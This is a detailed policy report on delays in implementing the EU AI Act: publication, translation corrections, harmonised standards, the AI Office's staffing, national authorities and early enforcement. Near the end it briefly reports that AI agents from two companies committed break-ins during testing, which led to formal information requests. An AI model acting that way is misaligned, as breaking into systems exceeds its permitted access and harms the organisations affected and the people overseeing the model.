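The Future of Privacy Forum's timeline from spring 2024 projected that the Act would be published in May and its prohibitions would apply from December, but they applied from 2 February 2025. Bertuzzi recalled that even the most conservative estimates in March had put entry into force in June at the latest, but the Act entered into force on 1 August. The law firm Osborne Clarke warned clients in June that every compliance deadline had slipped by several weeks "notwithstanding that the text is settled", and added that businesses would have more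 time to prepare (*EU delays compliance deadlines for the AI Act*, 2024).

The last administrative steps were therefore a bottleneck for the prohibitions and the duties on general-purpose models. If officials had published the Act a month earlier, those rules would have applied a month earlier. The delay was about two months compared with what people had expected, in a process that had started in April 2021.

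The Omnibus later replaced the dates for the high-risk rules, however, so any weeks that faster publication would have gained for them in 2024 no longer matter. Legislators also switched to fixed calendar dates for these rules, so slow legal-linguistic review could not have pushed back the new date of 2 December 2027. If the Omnibus had been late, the old rules would have started to apply.

The AI Act's slow publication in 2024 may have helped legislators postpone its stand-alone high-risk rules. If the Act had entered into force in early June 2024, those rules would have started to apply in early June 2026, before the Parliament had voted on the Omnibus. Legislators would presumably have started earlier or worked faster in that case, but the queue at the Official Journal gave them roughly two extra months that nobody had planned.

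### Errors that survived the review

Officials were still finding mistakes in the AI Act more than a year after its publication. The first notice in the table is the Council of the EU's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2025). The later ones, which the Council issued in December 2025, March 2026 and April 2026, have the same title.

| Date of notice | Languages | Example of a correction |
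|---|---|---|
| 17 September 2025 | Spanish, German, French, Irish, Lithuanian, Hungarian, Slovak, Slovenian, Swedish | A missing "not" in the German definition of biometric categorisation |
| 12 December 2025 | Dutch, Slovenian | A missing "not" in a Dutch recital on online spaces |
| 16 March 2026 | Czech | A duty to keep logs, placed on users instead of providers |
| 17 April 2026 | Spanish, Dutch | Numbering only |

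Eleven of the 24 languages appear at least once. The Council handled all the corrections under its procedure for "obvious errors" and gave governments three to eight days to comment.

The German error had the most serious potential consequences. The Act defines a biometric categorisation system as one that sorts people into categories by their biometric data, unless this is a strictly necessary side-function of another commercial service. The German version left out the "not" that creates this exception, so its definition covered only the side-functions, which legislators had meant to exclude. The Act bans some uses of biometric categorisation, and that ban had applied for more than seven months when the Council circulated the correction. A German court would probably have compared the other language versions and found the right meaning, but a company that relied on the German text would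 have had a decent argument against a fine.

The Czech error could also have mattered. Article 19 requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the systems' automatically generated logs, but the Czech version put this duty on users. Officials caught the error four and a half months before the rule was then due to apply. The Dutch error was easier to spot because the sentence contradicted itself, saying that online spaces were covered "because" they were not physical spaces.

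Other corrections change the meaning less sharply, though some concern central terms. The Lithuanian notice replaces the whole definition of an AI system, on which the scope of the Act depends. The Swedish definition of a provider had included anyone who "has" an AI system and puts it on the market, instead of anyone who has one developed and puts it on the market. The Slovenian text was corrected twice. The second correction replaced a phrase meaning roughly "high-efficiency capabilities" with "high-impact capabilities", the Act's test for the most powerful general-purpose models.

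*Correction of Errors in Legal Acts of the European Union* distinguishes deviations in translation from oversights in drafting. A third group of corrections here looks more like changes of mind about wording. The Spanish notice replaces one invented word for "deepfake" (close to "ultra-impersonation") with another (close to "ultra-falsification") throughout the text, and the Hungarian text similarly gets a new term for "serious incident".

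There is little evidence that haste before the election caused these errors. The review of the AI Act took longer than the usual eight weeks, and there is no count of corrections to comparable laws that went through the normal order. A very long text full of new technical terms might well have needed corrections even with a slower review. It is too early to compare the AI Act with the Omnibus, because the first of these notices for the AI Act came fourteen months after publication and the Omnibus was published little more than four months ago.

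### Guidelines in English first

Translation does not hold back the Commission's guidelines in the same way as legislation. The Commission approved its draft guidelines on prohibited AI practices on 4 February 2025 and those on the duties of general-purpose model providers on 18 July 2025. It published both drafts in English and left formal adoption until the other language versions were ready.

The Commission can do this because guidelines do not bind companies or courts, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They mainly tell companies how the Commission intends to apply the law. A legal department that reads English could use both documents the day they came out, while smaller firms had to wait or rely on machine translation. Formal adoption still has some value because the Court's case law requires an institution to give reasons if it departs from guidelines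 it has adopted on how it will use its own powers. Companies would probably find it harder to hold the Commission to a draft.

The English draft of the first guidelines appeared two days after the prohibitions began to apply, so translation did not make them late. The guidelines for general-purpose models came out fifteen days before the duties they explain took effect.

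## Standards records: planned and actual delivery dates

The Commission can publish guidelines in English as soon as it approves them. Harmonised standards take much longer to reach companies, because private organisations write them and national standards bodies vote on them before the Commission can give them legal effect. The Commission set written deadlines for the AI Act's standards, so planned and actual delivery dates are easier to compare here than at most other stages.

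### From request to citation

A harmonised standard begins with a standardisation request, a formal decision in which the Commission lists the legal requirements the standard must cover and sets a deadline. The Commission consults member states and interested groups before it adopts the request. CEN and CENELEC then have one month to accept or refuse it.

Experts join the committee through their national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany, and draft the text in working groups. They work by consensus, negotiating until nobody maintains a serious objection. Commission officials attend as observers, explain the law and point out problems, but they have no vote and write none of the text. The standards bodies set target dates for each draft, but in practice a draft moves to the next stage only when the experts agree.

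The national bodies then hold a twelve-week public enquiry, in which anyone can comment. The working group has to deal with every comment, which can take months. After that, the national bodies have eight weeks for a formal vote, in which they accept or reject the text but can no longer rewrite it. If the vote succeeds, CEN and CENELEC ratify and publish the standard. The whole process usually takes about three years.

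A standard that has gone on sale gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. The Commission first checks the standard against the Act and the request. If satisfied, it must cite the standard "without delay", but EU law sets no time limit. After citation, if a company has followed the standard, the authorities must prove that its product breaks the law, according to the Commission's answers to common questions about the standards. The Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

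### Two requests and two deadlines

The first request, known as M/593, dates from May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal. It set a deadline of April 2025, according to a presentation that JTC 21's secretariat gave to member state officials, circulated as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). (Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, gives August 2025 as the target. CEN and CENELEC had delivered nothing by either date.)

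The 2023 plan allowed 23 months for work that usually takes about 36, so a committee working at normal speed would have missed the deadline by about a year. The plan also covered ten subjects, including human oversight, accuracy, robustness, dataset quality and cybersecurity, and several of the ten had no established method for a standard to describe.

The Act passed in 2024 differed from the 2021 proposal, so the European Commission needed a new request. The Commission had announced the revision in its standardisation programme for 2024, according to a recital in the new request, but did not adopt it until the second quarter of 2025, at least eight months after the Act was published. This second request, M/613, repealed the first and moved the deadline to August 2026. JTC 21 kept drafting in the meantime, and its members could read the final Act, so the late request may have done little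 to slow their work, though the public record does not settle this.

The second plan had a more serious weakness because its deadline for finishing the standards fell in August 2026, and the high-risk rules were then due to apply on 2 August. Even if CEN and CENELEC had delivered everything on time, the Commission would still have had to assess the standards, and companies would have had to reorganise their work around them, after the rules had taken effect. By spring 2025, nobody could reasonably expect companies to have cited standards before the original date, however fast the committee worked.

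In September 2025 the JTC 21 secretariat told member states to expect the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. Legislators later cited the late standards when they postponed the high-risk rules.

The secretariat's presentation lists five foundational standards, and only one of them had become a cited standard by October 2026:

| Standard | Main subject | Position in October 2026 |
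|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | How a provider organises its compliance work | Cited |
| Risk management | Finding and reducing risks to people | Not cited |
| Trustworthiness framework | Logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness | Not cited |
| Cybersecurity | Protection against attacks on the system | Not cited |
| Conformity assessment framework | How to check a system before sale | Not cited |

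JTC 21 is also writing supplementary standards on datasets, bias and computer vision. The first standard delivered covers the provider's organisation. The four still missing include those that would help an engineer decide whether a particular hiring tool is accurate enough, so companies still lack the guidance they most need, given the Act's general wording.

### EN 18286 from request to citation

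EN 18286 sets out the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires of providers, meaning the documented procedures a company uses to control design, testing, data and monitoring after sale. The standard applies to every sector.

CEN and CENELEC planned to send the draft to public enquiry by 10 September 2025 but did so on 30 October, seven weeks late, according to *prEN 18286* (2026), an entry in the online standards shop iTeh Standards. The shop's entry for the finished text, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records that the formal vote closed on 11 June 2026. CEN-CENELEC announced the approval in *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) and expected a citation later in the year. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the adoption to 12 July, and CEN-CENELEC presented the published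 standard on 30 July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).

The Commission cited the standard through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which took effect on 14 October. It announced the citation on 19 October, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), published by the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es.

| Step | Usual length | EN 18286 | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
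| From request to draft ready for enquiry | No fixed limit | 29 months | 30 October 2025 |
| Enquiry, comment resolution and formal vote | 20 weeks, plus the time for comments | 32 weeks | 11 June 2026 |
| Adoption | A few weeks | 1 month | 12 July 2026 |
| Commission's assessment and citation | No fixed limit | 3 months | 14 October 2026 |
| Total from request to citation | About 3 years to publication alone | 41 months | |

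If the enquiry and the vote took their usual twelve and eight weeks, the experts had about twelve weeks to deal with the comments and prepare the final text, which is quick for a committee of this size. By then CEN and CENELEC had announced special measures to speed up the work (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025).

EN 18286 took about 38 months from request to adoption, close to the usual three years. It was adopted more than fourteen months after the first deadline and a few weeks before the second. The delay was therefore due at least as much to the schedule set in 2023 as to the committee's pace. Delivery by April 2025 would have needed either an unusually fast committee or a request issued in 2022, before the Parliament and the Council had settled what the law required.

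The measured time depends on the starting point, as it did in the American dispute over rulemaking. The first cited standard took more than five years from June 2021, when CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21. It probably took less than 38 months from the day experts began drafting the text, because they first had to find out whether an existing international standard would do.

Drafting took about 70% of the 41 months. The Commission's assessment took 8%, and immediate citation would have brought the standard forward only to July. But the later steps limit how soon any future standard can be cited. EN 18286 took 349 days from the start of the enquiry to citation. At the same speed, a standard would have to enter enquiry by 18 December 2026 to be cited by 2 December 2027, when the stand-alone high-risk rules start to apply. That would leave companies no time to adopt it before the rules apply. To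 give them six months, it would have had to enter enquiry in June 2026.

### Why drafting took so long

The people involved mostly agree on the causes of the delays, though they have reasons to favour some over others. The JTC 21 secretariat told member states that the standards are technically complex and the first of their kind, that consensus among many interests takes time, and that many of the experts were new to writing standards. Adam Leon Smith adds that the standards bodies had limited resources and that few European standards committees in recent decades have been as large or as varied in membership as JTC 21.

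JTC 21's experts come from organisations in more than 20 countries. A short-staffed office can usually shorten its queue by hiring, but adding members to a committee that works by consensus does not speed it up in the same way, since each can bring new objections as well as labour. JTC 21 seems to have had too few experienced drafters but a great many participants. The secretariat asked national bodies to support newly appointed experts and to send only comments that reflected a national consensus, which suggests that the number of comments was a burden.

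CEN and CENELEC do not pay most of these experts. Employers lend them or they volunteer their own time, and people with full-time jobs can attend only a limited number of meetings a month. The Commission subsidises some participation through its StandICT programme, which has given more than €7 million to over 900 European experts across all digital standards. That averages a little under €8,000 each, which covers travel and some weeks of work but is far less than the cost of employing a drafter for a year.

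International standards could have saved work, because agreements between the European and international bodies allow CEN to adopt an international text in full. The obvious candidate was ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI inside an organisation, but the Commission judged it unsuitable for Article 17. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission cited fundamental differences in the meaning of "risk" and the purpose of the management system. International management standards generally treat risk as a threat to an organisation's own objectives, while the Act is concerned with risks to other people's health, safety and rights. A company could therefore manage risks to its objectives very well and neglect the risks the Act covers.

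JTC 21 therefore had to write its own text, though the international route was not obviously faster. Adam Leon Smith reported in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that in autumn 2025 JTC 21's own draft overtook ISO/IEC 24970, a joint draft with the international bodies that had reached consensus but was still some weeks from its ballot.

The experts also disagreed about what the standards should contain, and the Commission had its own complaints. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft against a checklist. Among other things, a standard must leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests must be reproducible, and it must avoid interpreting the law. These conditions are demanding for a subject such as human oversight, where it is hard to say what a reproducible test would look like. The checklist also asks for requirements on products, not on the competence or resources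 of companies. Nobody can apply that literally to a quality management standard, because its whole subject is how a company works.

The officials found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards related to one another. This is the best evidence about the first deadline. Two months before the standards were due, the drafts still had basic design problems that faster typing, editing or voting would not have fixed.

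*European AI Standards* (2025), by Robert Kilian, Linda Jäck and Dominik Ebel, examines the problem from the users' side through interviews with 23 organisations. Interviewees worried that late standards would leave them too little time to comply. The study also describes how much more easily large companies can take part in standards work than small ones. Such interviews are good at finding problems that official timetables leave out, but a sample of 23 cannot show how common the problems are, and organisations that expect to bear the costs of a rule have an interest in a later deadline. The study tells us more about the effects of the delay than about its causes, because most of what slowed JTC 21 happened in meetings that outsiders do not attend.

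None of these accounts records the hours experts worked or how long drafts waited between meetings, so it is impossible to divide the 29 months into work, waiting and argument. The February 2025 review suggests that argument took up much of that time. If so, funding full-time drafters would have helped, but probably less than the length of the delay implies.

### Private standards as EU law

The Commission checks standards as closely as it does partly because of a 2016 Court of Justice ruling in a dispute about a cracked building in Dublin. A contractor, James Elliott Construction, blamed the crushed stone under the floors and sued the supplier. The Irish courts had to decide whether the stone met a European standard, and they asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret a standard written by a private organisation. The Court held that it could. A harmonised standard forms part of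 EU law once the Commission has published its reference, because the Commission requests the standard, monitors the work and decides whether to give it legal effect.

The ruling made the Commission responsible for standards it does not write. In response to the Court's reference to "detailed monitoring", the Commission revised its template for requests and issued guidance to its officials on checking standards. It also moved citations of standards from the notices section of the Official Journal to the legislation section, and each batch of standards now needs a formal legal decision.

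In many sectors, outside consultants assess standards for the Commission, which told the Ombudsman that standards commonly came back for further revision under this system. For AI, the Commission uses its own officials. Seven of them, including five from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act, are registered as observers in JTC 21 and raise objections during drafting. That may be why the final assessment of EN 18286 took only three months. It also means that some of the time spent on stricter checking falls within the 29 months of drafting, so a comparison of assessment times alone would miss it.

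A second case concerned access to standards. Standards bodies finance themselves partly by selling standards, so a company may have to pay to read a text that has legal effect. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for several toy safety standards. The Commission refused, but in March 2024 the Court of Justice overruled it, finding an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards because they were part of EU law.

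The Commission accepts that it must now disclose cited standards on request, but EN 18286 is still sold commercially. The standards bodies fear losing income, and the international organisations ISO and IEC took the Commission to court for releasing standards based on their texts. The dispute could slow later AI standards if ISO and IEC become less willing to let CEN and CENELEC turn their texts into harmonised standards. It probably had little effect on EN 18286, because the Commission had already rejected the international text over its content.

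### Delays in other sectors

The closest precedent for the late AI standards is the cybersecurity rules for radio equipment, which cover most wireless consumer devices. The Commission requested standards in August 2022 for rules due to apply in August 2024. When it became clear that the standards would not be ready, the Commission postponed the rules by a year. CEN and CENELEC finished the standards, the EN 18031 series, in August 2024. The Commission cited them in January 2025, with restrictions, because it thought some clauses were too weak to support a presumption of conformity. In the meantime, as Adam Leon Smith notes, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive assessment by a notified body.

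The radio standards took about two and a half years from request to citation, roughly a year less than EN 18286. They covered one subject and drew on a mature field. The sequence was otherwise the same: an optimistic deadline, late standards and a one-year postponement. All of this happened before the Commission made its second AI request, and the people who set the August 2026 deadline had a recent example of such delays.

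Delays in harmonised standards can last for years. The EU's Medical Device Regulation dates from 2017 and began to apply in May 2021. The Commission published its first list of harmonised standards two months later, and it contained five. In June 2026 the Commission was still adding references on basic matters such as biological evaluation and the symbols on packaging, according to the certification company DQS (*Updated EU harmonised standards under MDR*, 2026). In the meantime, manufacturers used standards that reflected the "state of the art" but gave no presumption of conformity. The revision of EN 197-1, a central cement standard, has lasted more than ten years.

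These cases are better evidence of duration than of the size of any backlog. A standard missing from the Official Journal may be unfinished, rejected or waiting for an official to read it, so a count of missing references would mix the three. For AI the distinction is clear so far. In October 2026 the four foundational standards without a citation were delayed in drafting or voting, or had only just reached the Commission, since CEN and CENELEC had published no AI Act standard before July.

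The medical device rules also show that a law can operate for years without a full set of harmonised standards, though companies and notified bodies found this expensive and slow. The length of the standards process is not evidence of whether this would have been workable for AI, with thousands of providers that have never dealt with a notified body.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Standards can become part of EU law, so outsiders may want to know who wrote them. In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the minutes of one of its working groups. In July, before it had an answer, the group complained to the European Ombudsman, arguing that a few large companies dominated the work and that the committee should follow the Commission's openness and balance rules for its own expert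 groups. The Commission answered the request in late August, saying it held neither the affiliations nor the minutes.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 with a letter titled *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. Detailed questions followed about how the Commission reconciled its limited role with the James Elliott ruling.

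The Commission answered in February 2026. It accepted responsibility for monitoring the process and checking the result, but said the standards bodies were responsible for the technical content. It cited a survey by a JTC 21 task group in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The survey does not quite answer the complaint, because "independents" could include consultants, whose clients the complainant wanted disclosed, and a headcount does not measure who has the time to write the drafts.

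The Commission also argued that conflict-of-interest rules modelled on those for its expert groups would exclude companies that sell AI systems, and much of the technical knowledge with them. This is a good argument against applying such rules to membership, but publishing people's affiliations would not exclude anyone. The objection to publishing them was that CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct protects participants' identities, and that disclosing working papers could harm the two bodies' commercial interests.

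Slow procedures also affect the balance of interests. The Commission's evaluation found that consumer, environmental and trade union groups struggle with the length of standards work and the cost of taking part. The EU pays an average of about €1.37 million a year to ANEC, the consumer group, and €366,000 to the trade union confederation for all their standards work. A committee that meets for five years favours organisations that can afford to send someone throughout. Faster procedures could therefore help smaller groups, unless the time was saved by shortening the enquiry, the only step open to people outside the committee.

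By April 2026 the Ombudsman was satisfied on several points but not on transparency. In a letter published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), she noted that the Court had required disclosure of finished standards but had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. She asked to meet Commission officials before mid-June.

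The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and that it reviews the substance of a standard before approving it. She also made suggestions for more openness and encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for it. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

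The inquiry took fourteen months, and the Commission cited EN 18286 before it ended. The published record contains no evidence that the inquiry slowed JTC 21, whose first deadline had passed before the complaint arrived. The inquiry's suggestions can still affect the four foundational standards to come, but they do not bind CEN and CENELEC. The public still has no established right to see the minutes.

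## Staffing records: the EU AI Office and national authorities

Employers lend most of the experts who write the AI Act's standards, but the people who enforce the Act must be on a public payroll. To hire them, the Commission needs money in its budget and candidates who meet its recruitment rules, and most member states first need a new national law. Critics have warned since 2024 that understaffing would slow enforcement. The AI Office has had its powers for four months, long enough for a first rough test of that claim.

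### Counting the AI Office

Published headcounts disagree mainly because they cover different groups of people. Two of the AI Office's units enforce the Act: AI Regulation and Compliance, and AI Safety, which deals with the most advanced models. The office as a whole also works on international coordination and on promoting useful applications of AI.

The earliest count in the table comes from *Getting serious about AI rules* by Voss (2024), a member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act. It separates the staff implementing the Act from other staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, a news article from autumn 2025, gives only the total. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, supplied the June 2026 figures in a parliamentary reply, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's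 AI Office*. The last two counts come from Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, both press reports published days before the enforcement powers began.

| Date | Whole office | Staff enforcing the Act | Safety unit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 | |
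| Autumn 2025 | Over 125 | | |
| June 2026 | Over 140 | | Over 40 |
| 28 July 2026 | | | 36 |
| About 1 August 2026 | | 71 (both units) | |

So about half of the office enforces the Act. The counts of 36 and 71 are consistent if the compliance unit has 35 people. The drop in the safety unit from "over 40" to 36 within weeks is harder to explain, though a few people may have left, or Virkkunen may have included trainees or national experts on loan. None of the counts comes with a definition of staff, so differences of four or five people mean little.

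The number of people working on the Act more than doubled in nineteen months, assuming Voss counted roughly the same jobs, while the whole AI Office grew by about two-thirds. But growth slowed as the enforcement date approached. The office gained about 40 people in the nine months to autumn 2025 and only about 15 in the next nine. It had planned to recruit 35 more by the end of 2025, for a total of about 160, but was still well short of that in June 2026. The Commission may have cut the plan, or departures may have offset new hires.

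### How the Commission hires

In July 2026 the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertised about 40 more posts in the two enforcement units, for technology specialists, lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals. The posts are to be filled over the course of 2027, which shows how slow recruitment can be even when it goes well. They depend on the EU's budget for 2027 and its long-term budget from 2028, and the Commission reserved the right to postpone or stop the recruitment.

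Candidates had until 8 September 2026 to fill in an online form. They had to register separately in the database of EPSO, the EU's staff selection office. When a post opens, managers search the forms for the best matches and may invite those people to a multiple-choice test and an interview. Passing the test does not guarantee an offer. Candidates must be EU citizens and know a second official EU language as well as their main one.

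Someone who applied on the last day and gets a job will therefore start between four and sixteen months later. A better-organised personnel department could shorten the selection process, but the rest of the delay is a wait for 2027 funding. The timing is odd because the Commission had known since the Act's publication in 2024 that its enforcement powers would begin in August 2026, yet these enforcement staff cannot arrive until at least five months after that date.

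The contracts are also unattractive to experienced engineers, who would have to give up a job elsewhere and move to Brussels with only one year guaranteed. Extensions can bring the total to six years. In the July 2026 amendment, legislators asked for enough "permanent personnel" in the AI Office, but these posts do not qualify.

Outside experts gave Transformer several other reasons for slow hiring. Advertised salaries were lightly taxed and ran from about $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at the top AI companies can earn millions. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said rigid pay scales leave little room to compete on salary. He also described an unwritten political preference for a balance among 27 nationalities, which further limits the choice of candidates. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface argued that the pool of European AI specialists is small and that many of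 them prefer the United States, London or Paris to Brussels. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI safety rules and funds Transformer's publisher, said some candidates took other jobs while waiting for an answer.

Most of these people want a larger office, and none of them offered data on how many candidates refused or withdrew. But the Commission's own hiring conditions support much of what they described. Pay and nationality rules limit who applies, and some applicants withdraw because the procedure is slow. A faster procedure would help only with the withdrawals.

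Senior posts took longest to fill. The safety unit still had no head in autumn 2025. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce an adviser until enforcement began, about nineteen months later. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, to the post.

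The Scientific Panel, a body of 60 experts who advise the AI Office and national authorities, was somewhat quicker to set up. The Commission invited applications on 16 June 2025, according to MLex's *Applications open for experts to EU's AI Scientific Panel* (2025), and closed them on 14 September. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the members on 1 June 2026, eight and a half months later. The Commission had to balance gender and nationality, with at most three members from any country, and each expert had to be independent of AI providers.

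The panel avoids one of the hiring rules, because up to a fifth of its members can come from outside the EU and its close partner countries. Its members include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The panel can also trigger enforcement, since its formal alert about a systemic risk allows the AI Office to evaluate the model concerned. But most members have university jobs, and 60 part-time advisers cannot run investigations. The panel's slow appointment did not delay the start of the powers, because the law had already fixed that date and the panel was ready two months before it.

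### The British comparison

Critics of the AI Office usually compare it with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced models. Voss put the institute at over 150 people in December 2024, five times the number then working on the AI Act. By August 2025 it had about 250, roughly 90 of them technical staff. It grew by about twelve people a month, while the whole AI Office grew by four or five.

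Transformer lists four advantages of the institute:

| | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Can exceed normal civil service rates | Fixed EU scales |
| Nationality | Nearly all, for many technical jobs | EU citizens only |
| Budget | £100 million at the start | €46.5 million |
| Set-up | Exempt from much civil service procedure | Part of the Commission |

The AI Office has lost people to the institute as well; at least two moved there in 2025.

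The comparison is good evidence that a shortage of experts is not the whole explanation, since London competes for the same people and also pays less than the AI companies. But the institute had every advantage in the table at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. It also has no law to enforce, so its staff can spend their time on models, whereas the AI Office needs lawyers, case handlers and paralegals to produce decisions that hold up in court. Matching the institute's headcount of 250 would therefore not be enough to make the AI Office a comparable laboratory.

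### How many people the work needs

Voss asked for more than 200 people in the two enforcement units by the end of 2025. He based the number on the size of other teams. Virkkunen had promised 200 people for the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and the British institute already had 150. Voss did not estimate how many hours the work would take.

The think tank Pour Demain later recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites the recommendation without the calculation behind it. Pour Demain's figure covers a narrower job than Voss's, because the compliance unit also deals with high-risk systems and banned practices. If the Commission fills all 40 new posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people at the end of 2027, fewer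 than either figure.

A better staffing estimate would start from the workload, because a target taken from another regulator assumes that the two have similar cases. The AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies in its first round of questions, so it has about two enforcers per company. The same staff also write guidelines, handle complaints and supervise the AI systems that the amendment transferred to Brussels. Any single number is uncertain, because the Office opened its complaint channels only in August and nobody yet knows how many complaints a normal year will bring.

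### National authorities

*Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study published in October 2025, reports that most member states were behind schedule a week before the 2 August 2025 deadline for designating national authorities. Later counts measure different things, since the Commission lists each state's single point of contact, the authority that represents the others, while the Future of Life Institute checks whether a state has designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority.

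| Date | States out of 27 | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 7 | Single points of contact |
| March 2026 | 8 | Single points of contact |
| April 2026 | 8, three of them awaiting final adoption | Single points of contact |
| 17 June 2026 | 9 | Both kinds of authority designated |

The September count comes from Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law firm's blog. The March count comes from *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament. The April count, from the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, is the latest official one.

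The official list probably understates progress. It had no entry for Denmark, whose law took effect on the day of the deadline, or for Finland, Hungary and Malta, all of which the Future of Life Institute counts as finished. But the institute also found twelve states with only a bill, an announcement or one of the two authorities, and six with none of these: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece.

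*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, argues that the member states did comply, because the existing regulators of toys, lifts, medical devices and other products automatically supervise the AI inside them, and governments had already notified about 2,000 of these regulators. The argument is fair for AI in regulated products, but it does not cover hiring software or credit scoring, which mostly have no product regulator. CMS's own examples include a Greek recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira, and notification does not show whether such bodies have anyone who can examine an AI system.

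Lack of staff or money does not explain the pattern well. Cyprus, Lithuania and Malta finished before Germany, France and the Netherlands, and rich Austria and Belgium had designated nobody. Spain created an AI agency in 2023, before the Act was passed, but in June 2026 its choice of notifying authority was still a proposal in a draft law. Most of the unfinished states were at a similar stage. The German cabinet adopted its bill in February 2026, six months after the deadline, and in June the bill still had to pass both chambers. Poland's lower house voted on 11 June. Hungary avoided this wait by using a government decree and Ireland by using a statutory instrument, neither of which needs full parliamentary procedure, though Denmark also avoided it with an ordinary law.

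The Act also required member states to name the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality and data protection authorities, which can demand documents about high-risk systems. All 27 have done so. Governments could list existing bodies without passing a law or deciding which ministry would take on the new task. The delays in setting up the Act's other authorities therefore seem to come mainly from passing national legislation and deciding who gets the job. Staffing may become the problem once those authorities exist, as it has for many data protection authorities.

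National delays already affect enforcement. Since August 2026, national authorities have been responsible for enforcing the bans and the new transparency rules against most AI systems. In a state that has not designated an authority, companies must follow those rules, but nobody can fine them for violations. The Commission can take such a state to court through an infringement procedure, which is slow.

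### Notified bodies

Notified bodies, the outside assessors, depend on the same designations because a notifying authority must approve them. The Future of Life Institute's country list implies that 18 of the 27 states still had no such authority in June 2026, since all twelve of the partly finished states had either only proposed one or not yet identified one. Germany, home of the TÜV testing companies, was among the 18. Neither the institute nor Marcelin says how many bodies had been approved under the Act.

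For now, the shortage matters less than that figure suggests. Only some high-risk systems need an outside assessment: certain biometric systems, and AI in products that already need one under other laws. A company can normally choose a notified body in another member state, so nine states could in principle serve the whole EU. The temporary permission for bodies approved under other product laws covers part of the gap until January 2028. After that, any delay in the approvals will delay AI in regulated products, whose rules start to apply in August 2028. A designation made in 2027 would leave little time for those approvals.

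### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office's powers over providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman confirmed on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Some accounts date the requests to September because the Commission repeated this on 1 September, as reported in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

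Some questions concerned copyright and the data that companies train on. Others concerned the security of the most advanced models, specifically how developers prevent theft, what access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), citing the news outlet Euractiv, reports that Virkkunen had left out some developers because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them.

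The October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic were separate and concerned break-ins by the two companies' agents during testing. Both companies had disclosed the break-ins in July and gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report of 14 October that the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Officials wanted more detail on the break-ins and on whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

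It is unclear whether the two companies also received requests in August. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that those requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, and that the Commission said it was in close contact with both. That suggests they did not receive any. On 9 October, however, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel, at a special meeting on loss of control over models, that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world.

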